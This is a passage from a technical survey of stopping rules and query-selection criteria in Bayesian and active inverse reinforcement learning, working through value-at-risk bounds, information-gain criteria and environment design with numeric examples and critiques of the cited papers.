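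They also deleted repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations, because pairs that occurred very often could dominate the likelihood. With a noisy expert, this discards the frequencies that indicate which action is better. If the expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, both actions will soon have appeared, and the shortened list will contain each of them once, so the posterior will favour neither.

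### A threshold on value-at-risk

The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest number that the regret stays at or below with posterior probability at least α. At the fork, the 95% value-at-risk is 2 after one demonstration and 0 after two. Requiring the value-at-risk to be at most ε is the same as requiring

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based a stopping rule on the value-at-risk of a policy's regret and wrote that they knew of no earlier rule like it. After each demonstration, their learner plans a policy for the most probable reward. It then computes this value-at-risk for that policy from each starting state and stops when the largest falls below ε.

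Checking each state separately doesn't limit the chance that the policy is bad in at least one state. Suppose 20 rewards each have a posterior probability of 5%, and each makes the policy bad in a different one of 20 states. In any one state the regret is small with probability 95%, so the learner stops, even though the policy is certain to be bad in one of the states.

To make ε easier to choose, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the value of the optimal policy, so that an ε of 5% means losing a twentieth of the best possible return. This fails when returns are negative. If the best policy from some state returns −20 and the learned policy returns −40, the formula gives −100%, which is below any positive threshold. The normalised regret that Trinh and colleagues later adopted avoids this problem by using a random policy as the reference.

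Brown and colleagues didn't test when their rule would stop. Their closest evidence comes from a simulated table-setting task in which a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon. Averaged over 100 trials, the 95% value-at-risk of the placement error fell with more demonstrations but stayed above the largest error on 200 test arrangements. In this task, a learner that stopped once this bound was small would therefore usually have been right to stop.

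Any rule of this kind ignores the remaining 5% of cases. In an earlier example, the posterior put 1% on a reward under which the agent would lose 1,000. The 95% value-at-risk is 0, but the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, known as the conditional value-at-risk, is 200. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that ignoring the tail has a practical advantage, because a learner can bound the value-at-risk from samples without knowing how large the worst loss could be. Bounds on the conditional value-at-risk or the expected loss require a known limit on the worst loss. To account for rare catastrophes, the learner should use a higher α or a different measure.

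### From samples to a stopping decision

Trinh and colleagues define "demonstration sufficiency" as the point at which the value-at-risk of the learner's normalised regret is at most ε. They average regret over the starting states, so a policy can pass while doing badly from a few of them. For example, if there are 36 equally likely starting squares and a random policy has about the same regret from each, a learned policy that is perfect from 35 of them and no better than random from the other has a normalised regret of only about 3%.

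The loop runs as follows.

1. Receive one demonstration and update the posterior.
2. Draw n rewards from the posterior, and plan a policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the normalised regret of that policy.
4. Sort the n regrets from smallest to largest and take the kth.
5. Stop if it is at most ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The choice of k must allow for sampling error, because the 95th smallest of 100 sampled regrets falls below the true 95th percentile more than half the time. Brown and Niekum derived a safer choice, which is easiest to see when k = n. An independent sample from a continuous distribution lies below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so all 59 of 59 samples do so with probability 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. The largest of 59 samples is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with just over 95% confidence. With 58 samples the confidence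 is just under 95%, so 59 is the smallest sample size that gives at least 95% confidence.

For larger n, the kth smallest sample falls below the percentile only if at least k of the n samples do, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. With 1,000 samples, k is 962, so the learner may stop when at most 38 of the sampled rewards give a regret above ε.

The formula for k in the main text of Trinh and colleagues' paper gives a value that is one too small. For 59 samples, it selects the 58th, which lowers the confidence to 80%. The approximation in their pseudocode, which Brown and Niekum also use, correctly selects the 59th. The error hardly matters with hundreds of samples.

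A learner that draws too few samples needs more demonstrations before it stops. At the fork, 95.5% of the posterior has an acceptable regret after two demonstrations, but a learner that requires all 59 samples to be acceptable would stop then only 7% of the time. After three demonstrations it would stop 44% of the time, whereas a learner with 1,000 samples would almost always stop. The extra samples take a few more minutes to compute but can reduce the time a person spends giving demonstrations.

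The calculation also assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are similar. If 59 correlated samples carry as much information as 20 independent ones, the probability that all of them fall below the 95th percentile is about 36%, not 5%. Keeping only every 20th step reduces the correlation but doesn't guarantee independence.

### Simulated demonstrators

Brown and Niekum had already tested the bound itself on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. They drew the true weights uniformly, matching the learner's prior, and the demonstrator acted optimally. In one experiment, they bounded the regret of a policy learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The 95% value-at-risk bound fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.13 after nine, on a scale where returns lie between −10 and 10. The bound was above the true regret 98% of the time. Trinh and colleagues found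 similar results for normalised regret on 5 × 5 grids with four features, where the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and almost always held.

They then tested the stopping rule in two environments with a finite number of states, a gridworld and a road with traffic, and two continuous ones, a lunar lander and Lavaworld, where a robot has to reach a goal smoothly without touching lava. In the finite environments, the simulated demonstrator gave an optimal action in a randomly chosen state. In the continuous ones, it gave an optimal trajectory from a randomly chosen state. The rule used α = 0.95 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

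Trinh and colleagues found no earlier rule to compare theirs with, so they adapted two from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for p demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets aside every ith demonstration and stops when the learned policy agrees with all the ones set aside.

They scored each rule by

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

Here TP counts the cases where the learner stopped with a true regret of at most ε, FP counts those where it stopped with a larger regret, and FN counts those where it continued even though its regret was already at most ε. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 at every threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule.

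The convergence rule needed even fewer demonstrations, with a median difference of 12%, but had a much lower F1 score. It can stop because several demonstrations in a row happened to provide the same information. In the continuous environments, the value-at-risk rule used fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not significantly different from the validation rule's.

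An F1 score is a coarse way to check a guarantee about errors, because it counts a wasteful delay the same as a dangerous early stop. A learner that stops 100 times, five of them too early, and never waits too long scores 0.974. Scores near 1 are therefore compatible with the intended 95%, but a user who wants to know how often the learner stops too early needs the false positives reported separately.

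In the same paper, a second rule stops when the learned policy probably improves on an existing one by a chosen percentage. For required improvements of 20%, 40% and 60%, its F1 scores were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 in the discrete environments and 0.99 for all three in the continuous ones. The lower scores came from stopping too late rather than too early. The rule divides the improvement by the existing policy's value, so it gives the wrong sign when that value is negative. For example, replacing a policy worth −50 with one worth 48.5 counts as a change of −197%.

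Letting the learner choose the state for each demonstration reduced the share of states it needed by about 13% on average under either rule, with no loss of accuracy. Trinh and colleagues measured this only in the two discrete environments. They also compared informative demonstrations with ambiguous ones, such as repeats or moves that would make sense under many rewards. The learner correctly required more demonstrations when they were ambiguous.

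Noisy demonstrations are harder to handle. In a small experiment, Trinh and colleagues replaced a growing share of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones. Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were suboptimal, and the false positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% were. The learner was wrong more often as the noise increased, but the number of demonstrations it requested showed no trend and varied by only about 6% either way. A learner that accounted for the noise would have requested more, because noise makes each demonstration less informative. Brown and Niekum similarly found that the bounds were often too low when the learner overestimated the demonstrator's reliability.

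### Eleven people

Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 people from a university campus. Each taught the learner in six rounds, one for each combination of two environments and three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The value-at-risk rule had a threshold of 0.3. In the gridworld, participants received a reward function to teach, and in the driving task they wrote their own. They gave demonstrations one at a time until the learner stopped, then rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched their intentions.

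| | Value-at-risk | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: mean rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: mean rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both environments, but the differences in ratings were not, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. With 11 people, the study can't show that participants liked the resulting policies better, nor can it rule out a sizeable difference. The ratings also don't test the guarantee, which concerns regret under the participant's reward function.

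At the same threshold, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrator, even though 14% of their actions in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative states, whereas the simulation picked states at random. If so, the choice of states also carried information about the reward, which the likelihood leaves out because it only models which action a person takes in a given state.

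### Twenty-odd demonstrations or 1.6 million

Trinh and colleagues compare their value-at-risk rule with earlier theoretical bounds on the number of demonstrations needed. For a threshold of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's bound gives 1,624,056 demonstrations, and a later bound by Syed and Schapire gives 3,654,126. For a threshold of 0.5, the bounds give 64,963 and 146,166. The value-at-risk rule needed demonstrations in about two-thirds of the states in the discrete environments, which would be 24 single actions on a grid of 36 squares, and about six trajectories in the continuous environments.

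The comparison uses 0.1 in two different units. With four features, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's formula reproduces the 1,624,056 exactly if ε = 0.1 is an amount of return. In the value-at-risk rule, 0.1 is a fraction of the regret of random behaviour. With rewards of at most 1 and this discount factor, returns can be as large as 20. If random behaviour has a regret of 5, a tenth of that is 0.5, and the formula gives 64,963 trajectories, 25 times fewer. That is still an enormous number, so the mismatch in units explains only part of the difference.

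Most of the remaining difference between the two learners comes from their assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's learner needs an accurate average of how often the expert encounters each feature, and it does not use the alternatives that the expert turned down. The Bayesian learner is given the dynamics and assumes that the expert usually picks actions with a high Q\*. It therefore treats each choice as evidence against every reward that favours another action, so two choices were enough at the fork.

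The guarantees also differ. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds with probability 95% whatever the true weights are. Under the Bayesian guarantee, rewards with a large regret have a total posterior probability of at most 5% given the demonstrations collected. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior and on β, neither of which enters Abbeel and Ng's formula.

One query per state is a more useful benchmark than 1.6 million, because it is enough to copy an optimal expert. The simulated demonstrator in the discrete tests was optimal, so this benchmark applies, and the value-at-risk rule needed about a third fewer queries. The rule saves more when people choose good examples, and its advantage is much larger in continuous environments, where no learner can ask about every state.

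### Does checking after every demonstration do harm?

A bandit learner that checks an ordinary 95% interval after every sample is wrong far more than 5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues' Bayesian learner also checks after every demonstration, and they don't correct for the repeated checking. Whether they should depends on what the 95% means.

The posterior needs no correction for repeated checking. The learner decides whether to stop using only the data, so given the data, the decision has the same probability under every reward and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The same holds for its choice of queries. If the learner stops only when the posterior probability that its regret is within ε is at least 95%, then across many tasks whose rewards come from the prior and whose experts behave as the likelihood assumes, its regret is within ε in at least 95% of those where it stops, however often it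 checked.

A PAC guarantee is stronger because it must hold for each reward separately. In the earlier state with two actions and β = 1, suppose the gap D is either +1 or −1. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior passes 95% when one action leads by three choices. This rule is the same as Wald's test, and it errs 4.7% of the time for either value of D. If the prior instead gives +1 a probability of 95%, the learner stops before making any queries. It is then wrong on 5% of tasks drawn from that prior, which satisfies the 95% threshold on average, but it is wrong on every task where D is −1.

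The guarantee also fails if the prior is wrong. If the true gap is 0.2 but the prior puts all its probability on 1, waiting for a lead of three gives the wrong action 35% of the time. The wrong action loses only 0.2 in reward here, which may be acceptable, but the learner still reports 95% confidence.

Repeated checks do harm the other part of the procedure, which uses random samples to bound the value-at-risk. Suppose the true value-at-risk stays just above ε for 20 checks, and the learner draws 59 fresh samples each time. Each check has a 4.85% chance of wrongly telling the learner to stop because the samples are unusually favourable, so the learner stops too early with a probability of about 63%. Correcting this takes more computing time but no further demonstrations. Giving check t a share 6δ/(π²t²) of the failure probability, as in the simplest confidence sequence, raises the number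 of samples from 59 to 69 at the first check and to 185 at the 20th.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it reveals

Comparisons between trajectories can update a posterior just as demonstrations do, so a stopping rule based on regret could use them too. In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown lists performance bounds for any type of human feedback as a research goal.

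Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, took a different approach, with no target error at all. Their learner starts from a few demonstrations and then shows the person pairs of trajectories, asking which is better. Each question Q has an information gain, the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior, and a cost c(Q), which might reflect the time it takes to answer. The learner picks the question with the largest

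information gain − c(Q)

and stops when even this question scores below zero. An answer to a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit, so no question is worth asking if it costs more than that.

Under this rule, collection can continue long after the policy is settled. At the fork, suppose another demonstration is worth collecting only if its information gain is at least 0.1 bits. After two demonstrations of the long road, a third still has a gain of 0.22 bits, mostly because it helps to tell a medium penalty from a severe one. If the expert keeps taking the long road, the gain falls below 0.1 bits only after the seventh demonstration, whereas the rule based on regret could stop after the second. The extra demonstrations are useful only if the agent will face a choice that depends on the size of the penalty. The user also has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time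 is worth, which may be no easier than choosing ε.

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that stopping is optimal exactly when the best question has a negative score. Their proof compares the joint information from a series of questions with the sum of what each would give alone. That argument works for questions fixed in advance, but one answer can make the next question more valuable.

The rule can stop too early because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a person has ordinary preferences with probability 90%, and otherwise has one of 1,024 equally likely unusual ones. They answer every yes-or-no question correctly, and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best single question is whether their preferences are ordinary. It gains only 0.47 bits on average, so the rule stops without asking anything. But if the answer is no, ten more questions can gain one bit each and identify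 the preferences exactly. Asking the first question, and the other ten only when needed, gains 1.47 bits on average for an average penalty of 1 bit.

In simulations across four environments, the rule stopped near the point that maximised total information gain minus total cost. Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favoured easily interpreted questions. They tuned its overall level on 100 simulated users, looking for the point where the learned weights had stopped improving, and tested it on 100 others. Finding that point required the users' true weights. The test shows that a well-chosen cost leads to sensible stopping times, but it doesn't measure the regret of the resulting policies.

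Permanently ending the questions may be a mistake if the system keeps operating and can still reach a person. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a bandit where each action gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 that it does not see. The reward depends partly on a person's preferences, and each question about them carries a penalty of 1. An agent that gathers information for a fixed number of rounds and then only acts may settle on the wrong action. It then loses about the same amount in every later round, so its expected total loss grows in proportion to the length of the deployment. They see the same pattern in current practice with language models, where developers collect human feedback before deployment and then use what the model has learned.

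In simulations with 16 arms, agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds often still missed the best arm. Asking questions at regular intervals forever doesn't help either, because the loss from asking then grows in proportion to time. With information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss of each choice against the information it yields, total loss grew roughly as the square root of time.

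A stopping rule with a target error ε allows this kind of loss. An agent that may lose 0.01 per round may lose 10,000 over a million rounds, even though asking a question loses only 1. The user can make ε smaller for a longer deployment. Jeon and Van Roy prove their negative result for a questioning phase whose length doesn't depend on the horizon. An agent that knows it will run for T rounds can gather information for about T^(2/3) rounds, which is enough to drive the average loss per round towards zero as T grows.

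## Choosing which demonstration to request next

A learner that stops once the posterior probability of a large regret is low may never stop if it chooses its queries poorly. For example, if it keeps requesting demonstrations from a square where every action is equally good, the posterior doesn't change, so the learner never meets the stopping condition. As with LUCB, the guarantee holds however the learner chooses its queries.

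### Binary search over candidate rewards

A learner might have to find a goal in a corridor of 1,001 squares, hidden in one of the 1,000 gaps between neighbouring squares. In every square, the expert steps towards the goal. If the expert is perfect, each query in the middle of the remaining gaps rules out half of them, so the learner finds the goal in ten queries.

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) extends this kind of search to IRL with an expert who makes mistakes. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and works out the best action in every state under each one. It merges states that have the same best action under every candidate, which leaves fewer queries to consider. Then, for each action in each state, it adds up the current probabilities of the candidates under which that action is best. It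 queries the state where the highest total is smallest. With two actions, this is the state where the two totals are closest to equal.

After the expert answers, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate that recommended the expert's action by q, its estimate of how often the expert acts correctly. It multiplies the probability of every other candidate by a smaller number u, its estimate of how often the expert takes each wrong action. Once nearly all the probability is on one gap in the corridor, no square has a close vote. The two squares beside that gap have lopsided votes in opposite directions, and the learner queries one of them at random.

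With N candidates, Melo and Lopes prove that the most probable one is wrong after t queries with probability at most

N(1 − λ)^t,

where λ depends on the expert's reliability and on how informative the queries can be. In the corridor, an expert who is right with probability p gives

λ = ¼ × [p(q − u)/q − (1 − p)(q − u)/u].

If p = 0.9 and the learner cautiously assumes q = 0.8 and u = 0.2, then λ is about 0.094, and 101 queries are enough for a failure probability of 5%. A corridor with a million gaps would need only 171 queries.

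The published algorithm has no stopping rule, but a user who knows N and a lower bound on λ can calculate a sufficient number of queries beforehand. The calculation doesn't allow for a target error, because the learner has to find exactly the right candidate. If the expert is so nearly indifferent in some square that they step the right way only 50.5% of the time, the formula gives about 790,000 queries, even if a mistake there would barely affect the return.

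The proof also needs a structure like the corridor's, where neighbouring squares differ under a single candidate. Melo and Lopes point out that IRL problems lose this structure when rewards are unrestricted. Each of the 4⁶⁴ policies on an eight-by-eight grid is then optimal under some reward, so the learner has to sample every state. Lopes and colleagues likewise saw no advantage from choosing queries when every square had its own unrelated reward.

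Bajgar and colleagues describe their guarantee, covered later in this section, as the first for active IRL with a noisy expert. Melo and Lopes had proved one twelve years earlier, but for a narrower problem in which the list of candidates is finite and the expert's error rate doesn't depend on how bad a mistake is.

### Where the policy is uncertain or risky

Lopes and colleagues query the state where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities, as measured by entropy. Bajgar and colleagues construct an example where this uncertainty is high even though the best action is known. In one state, action a is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and action b is worth 1, so a is certainly better. In another, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the better action is unknown. They calculate an entropy of 1 bit for the first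 state and 0.86 bits for the second, so the criterion selects the first.

The example fails against the usual form of the criterion, which sorts the action probabilities into buckets before computing the entropy. With β = 2, the expert takes a in the first state with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. If there are ten buckets, both probabilities fall into the same one, so the entropy is zero and the learner correctly queries the other state. The objection still holds for smaller gaps. If the two possible values of a are 1.5 and 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88, which fall into different buckets, and the entropy is 1 bit again.

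Brown and colleagues query the state from which the learned policy has the largest value-at-risk, which they also compare with ε to decide when to stop. Similarly, LUCB pulls the two arms that prevent it from stopping. But a large loss from one state can come from a bad choice in a later state.

Suppose both actions in state 1 lead to state 2. One action in state 1 earns 2 and the other −2, one action in state 2 earns 10 and the other −10, and the learner doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, wrong guesses in both states lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from state 1, and a wrong guess in state 2 loses 20 from there. These are also the 90% values-at-risk, so the learner queries state 1. A clear answer lowers the largest value-at-risk only to 20, whereas a clear answer in state 2 would have lowered it to 4. With ε = 5, a learner that asks in state 2 stops after one query, and one that follows the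 criterion needs two. (Bajgar and colleagues, who devised this example, give values-at-risk half as large, which leads to the same choice.)

This difficulty does not arise if the expert demonstrates whole trajectories, because every trajectory from state 1 passes through state 2. Bajgar and colleagues consider the criterion a strong option, and on an eight-by-eight grid it performed about as well as their own methods.

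### The jail

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a criterion for choosing whole trajectories to request. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner predicts the expert's action in each state by averaging over the posterior, and computes the entropy of that prediction. It then requests the trajectory along which it expects the largest total entropy.

This fails on the six-by-six grid with the jail in one corner. In the experiments, the agent can also stay where it is, which makes five actions. In jail, all five have the same effect, so a Boltzmann-rational expert takes each with probability 1/5. The prediction therefore has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the largest possible value. Because the agent never leaves, every further step adds the same amount. The learner requests a trajectory starting in the jail, learns nothing, and requests another. In all 16 runs it was still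 doing so when the budget ran out, while both methods that Bajgar and colleagues propose found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations.

Here, a value-at-risk threshold that the prior doesn't already satisfy will never be met. The convergence rule that Trinh and colleagues tested, which stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, would end collection almost immediately and return an untrained policy.

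Action entropy fails as a criterion because it treats the expert's own randomness as uncertainty the learner could resolve. Expected information gain subtracts that randomness. It is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the learner knew the reward. In jail, this is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0 bits. At a fork where the expert goes left 90% of the time under one reward and 10% under another, with both rewards equally likely, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Information gain therefore ranks the fork above the jail, reversing the order given by action entropy.

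### Information about the reward or about regret

The simplest such criterion, which Bajgar and colleagues call Reward-EIG (expected information gain), picks the starting state whose trajectory is expected to reveal the most about the reward. It suits a researcher who wants to learn the reward itself, for example to understand what a mouse in a maze is looking for, but it can waste queries when the aim is only a good policy.

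Maximising information about the policy's regret instead can miss useful queries. Suppose action a₀ returns 0, while a₁ and a₂ return 50 and −100 in an unknown order. The learner plans to take a₀, because the other two average −25. Its regret is then certain to be 50. A query has no uncertainty about regret to reduce, so the criterion scores this state zero, although a single answer from a reliable expert would gain the learner 50.

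PAC-EIG, the criterion that Bajgar and colleagues recommend for learning a policy, avoids this by comparing the learner's action with each alternative separately. In the example, the regret relative to a₁ is either 50 or 0, and so is the regret relative to a₂. Both are uncertain, so the query has value. For every state s and alternative action a, the criterion sorts the regret

max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, learner's action)}

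into one of three classes:

- "correct" if it is zero;
- "approximately correct" if it is above zero but below ε(1 − γ);
- "not correct" if it is ε(1 − γ) or more.

The learner requests a demonstration at the state where it should learn the most about all of these classes together. The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because losses accumulate over successive actions. If every action loses less than ε(1 − γ), the discounted total loss is less than ε(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = ε.

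The middle class is included for the proof. An expert behaves almost identically whether an alternative is better by slightly more or slightly less than the threshold, so with only two classes, a query might give almost no information about which is true. The middle class guarantees a minimum difference in the expert's behaviour between "correct" and "not correct".

The learner estimates the information gain from posterior samples of Q\*. The scoring takes almost no time, but updating the posterior took between five seconds and five minutes per query in the experiments, depending on the grid. At five minutes per query, a person would wait about four hours over 50 queries.

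### Why the learner must eventually stop

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG takes a finite expected number of queries to reach a policy whose regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. That requirement is essentially the condition in a value-at-risk stopping rule, so a learner that checks it after every query will eventually stop.

If the condition doesn't hold yet, the regret is at least ε with probability above δ. When the regret is that large, the learner's action in some state must lose at least ε(1 − γ), since smaller losses couldn't add up to ε. There are S states, so in at least one of them the learner's action loses this much with probability at least δ/S. At least one of the A − 1 alternatives in that state is then better by at least this much with probability at least δ/(S(A − 1)).

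But the learner's action may also be right. While it is collecting data, the learner always plans to take the action most likely to be optimal, and with A actions to choose from, that one is optimal with probability at least 1/A. So there are two live possibilities, and a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves differently under each. If the alternative is better by ε(1 − γ), the expert prefers it by a factor of at least exp(βε(1 − γ)). If the learner's action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as the alternative. Watching the expert in this state therefore yields, on average, at least

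I_min = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

of information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The total that the learner can find out is limited. For each state there are A(A − 1) pairs of a possible learner's action and an alternative, each pair has three classes, and the entropy of three classes is at most ln 3. The initial uncertainty is therefore at most ln(3) × SA(A − 1). Each query made before the condition holds removes at least I_min on average, so the expected number of queries is at most

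ln(3) × SA(A − 1) / I_min.

The average is over rewards drawn from the prior and over the expert's answers. For a particular reward, the learner may need many more queries than it does on average.

### 2.4 trillion queries and 50

For an eight-by-eight grid with four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent β(1 − γ)ε is 0.02, and (1 − exp(−0.02))² is about 0.00039. This gives

I_min = 0.1 × 0.00039 / (4 × 16 × 27 × 64) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

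The initial uncertainty is at most 1.0986 × 64 × 12, or about 844 nats. Dividing one by the other gives a bound of 2.4 trillion queries. The same calculation for other grids shows that the bound depends strongly on the number of actions.

| Grid | Actions | β | Bound on expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.7 billion |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 trillion |
| 8 × 8 | 5 | 2 | 14.7 trillion |
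| 10 × 10 | 5 | 4 | 9.1 trillion |

The problem is hard at this target error because, in the worst case, the learner has to detect gaps of 0.01, but it is easier than the table suggests. With two actions and a gap of plus or minus 0.01 in every state, Wald's sequential test would find the better action in all 64 states in about two million queries, with a total failure probability of 10%. The bound in the first row is about 1,800 times as large. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight and regard it mainly as a proof that the learner can't get stuck.

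The learner needed far fewer queries in their experiments. These used a ten-by-ten grid with five actions and β = 4. Each square had its own random reward, mostly between −10 and 10, and the task always began in one of two squares. In each query, the learner asked for a single action. By the 50th query, it had a true regret of zero and met the condition for ε = δ = 0.1. This is half a query per square, compared with the 9.1 trillion in the last row.

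That learner used a modified criterion, which multiplies the regret in each state by the expected discounted number of visits the learned policy makes to it, so states that the policy never reaches from the two starting squares have no influence. Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk criterion both left clearly higher regret than the modified criterion, and plain PAC-EIG did no better than either. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that the weighting caused the lower regret.

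They prove the bound only for the plain version, and the proof doesn't directly extend to the weighted one. The weighted criterion keeps the threshold of 0.01 for each state, but the total regret is the sum of the weighted regrets over all states. With 100 states, each weighted regret could be just below 0.01 and the total close to 1, ten times the target. A weighted threshold of ε/S, here 0.001, would fix this step.

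The weighting matters less when the task can start anywhere. On an eight-by-eight grid with uniformly random starting squares and β = 2, the criteria based on regret and on reward did about equally well on both measures. The action-entropy criterion still stopped making progress after about 50 queries, because it kept choosing squares with several equally good actions.

### Choosing the world in which the expert acts

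One set of dynamics leaves some features of the reward undetermined, however well a learner chooses its starting states. A learner that can also change the dynamics can learn much more about the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) shows how few demonstrations a learner needs when it can change everything about the task.

They assume a perfect expert whose reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. They set the reward of one reference state to 0, which is safe because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in their tasks. The learner builds a world where, from each other state, the expert can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there forever. The learner also adds a known bonus to the reward of each of those other states. The expert stays in a state if the reward plus the bonus is positive and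 leaves if the sum is negative, so the learner finds out whether the original reward is above or below a value the learner chose.

Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. After k demonstrations, the midpoint of each range is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true reward. Getting within 0.01 takes seven demonstrations regardless of the number of states, so the stopping point is known in advance. The count is this low because each demonstration shows how often the expert visits every state. With 64 states, seven demonstrations contain 441 separate choices. A single mistake by the expert permanently sends the search into the wrong half of a range.

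Amin and colleagues also study what happens when the learner can't choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each task that comes up, and the person demonstrates only if the policy would lose more than ε. With d unknown weights between −1 and 1 and suitably scaled features, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For three weights and ε = 0.1, this is 101. The bound limits the number of demonstrations without any stopping rule, but it doesn't tell the learner when it has made its last mistake. A long run of success may only mean that the tasks have been familiar, so the person has to keep watching.

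### Which worlds are informative

Experimenters can usually choose from only a limited set of worlds, such as a few road layouts in a driving simulator. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner picks the one where it expects its current estimate to do worst. This method worked better than random choice in experiments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it has no theoretical guarantee, and they set out to provide one.

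Their method is easiest to follow with three layouts that each offer a single choice:

- layout A: cross mud or cross lava;
- layout B: cross mud or take a road of known cost;
- layout C: cross lava or take the road.

Let β = 1, and suppose the options are so close in value that the expert picks each about half the time. Layout A reveals the difference between the penalties for mud and lava, and layout B reveals the penalty for mud. After 100 demonstrations in A and four in B, the learner knows the difference well but the penalty for mud poorly. It can combine the two estimates to work out the penalty for lava, although it has never seen the expert choose between lava and the road.

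Villin and colleagues describe this with an information matrix H_P for each set of dynamics P. It measures how strongly the expert's behaviour under P reacts to small changes in the reward weights. Adding up the matrices of all past demonstrations gives H_k, the information after k rounds. For one demonstration per round, the information gain of P is

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v),

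where v ranges over the directions in which the weights could be wrong and demonstrations in the available worlds could reveal it. The gain is large if P depends heavily on some combination of weights that the learner knows little about.

In the example, the gain is 1/100 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26 for C, so a learner that always queries the world with the largest gain would choose C. If the agent also chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the average loss from planning with the current estimate is about half the gain, so the learned reward is least reliable where a demonstration would help most. A hundred further demonstrations in A would only reduce the gain of C to 0.255, while a hundred in B would reduce it to 0.02.

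H_P depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. If lava is much worse than mud, the expert almost never crosses it, and a demonstration in A reveals very little. The method of Villin and colleagues therefore begins with a warm-up that cycles through all the worlds. The warm-up should last until the learner has enough information in every direction that at least one available world can reveal. The learner then computes the gains from its current reward estimate and queries the world with the largest gain.

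Once the warm-up is complete, the estimated weights θ̂ satisfy

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H_k (θ̂ − θ) ≤ b_k, where b_k ≈ 40 d\* ln(3β d\* k / δ),

in every remaining round up to a preset maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights θ that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow where the learner has much information and wide where it has little. The effective dimension d\* is roughly the number of directions the worlds can reveal, adjusted for randomness in the dynamics and in the expert.

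Because the learner always queries the world it can still learn the most from, the largest gain falls roughly as 1/k, which produces the 1/n rate for the loss mentioned earlier. That rate depends on the number of identifiable directions, whereas the guarantee for simple cycling depends on the number of worlds. This helps when a user has a thousand layouts but only three unknown weights, because cycling would use most of its queries on redundant worlds.

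### The mazes

One experiment used 100 random mazes of 49 squares, in which the expert moves towards one of three goals and waits there. A learner that relied on the information gain from the first query onward needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. A learner that used the first third of its trajectories for the warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

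The fivefold saving is an experimental result that the theory doesn't predict. In these experiments every action in every square has its own unknown reward, which makes 245 weights. Each square that the agent can reach contributes at least four identifiable directions, because the expert's choice among five actions reveals four differences. An almost empty maze therefore has nearly 200 identifiable directions. This exceeds the number of mazes, so the proven rate for choosing by information gain is no better than the rate for cycling through the mazes.

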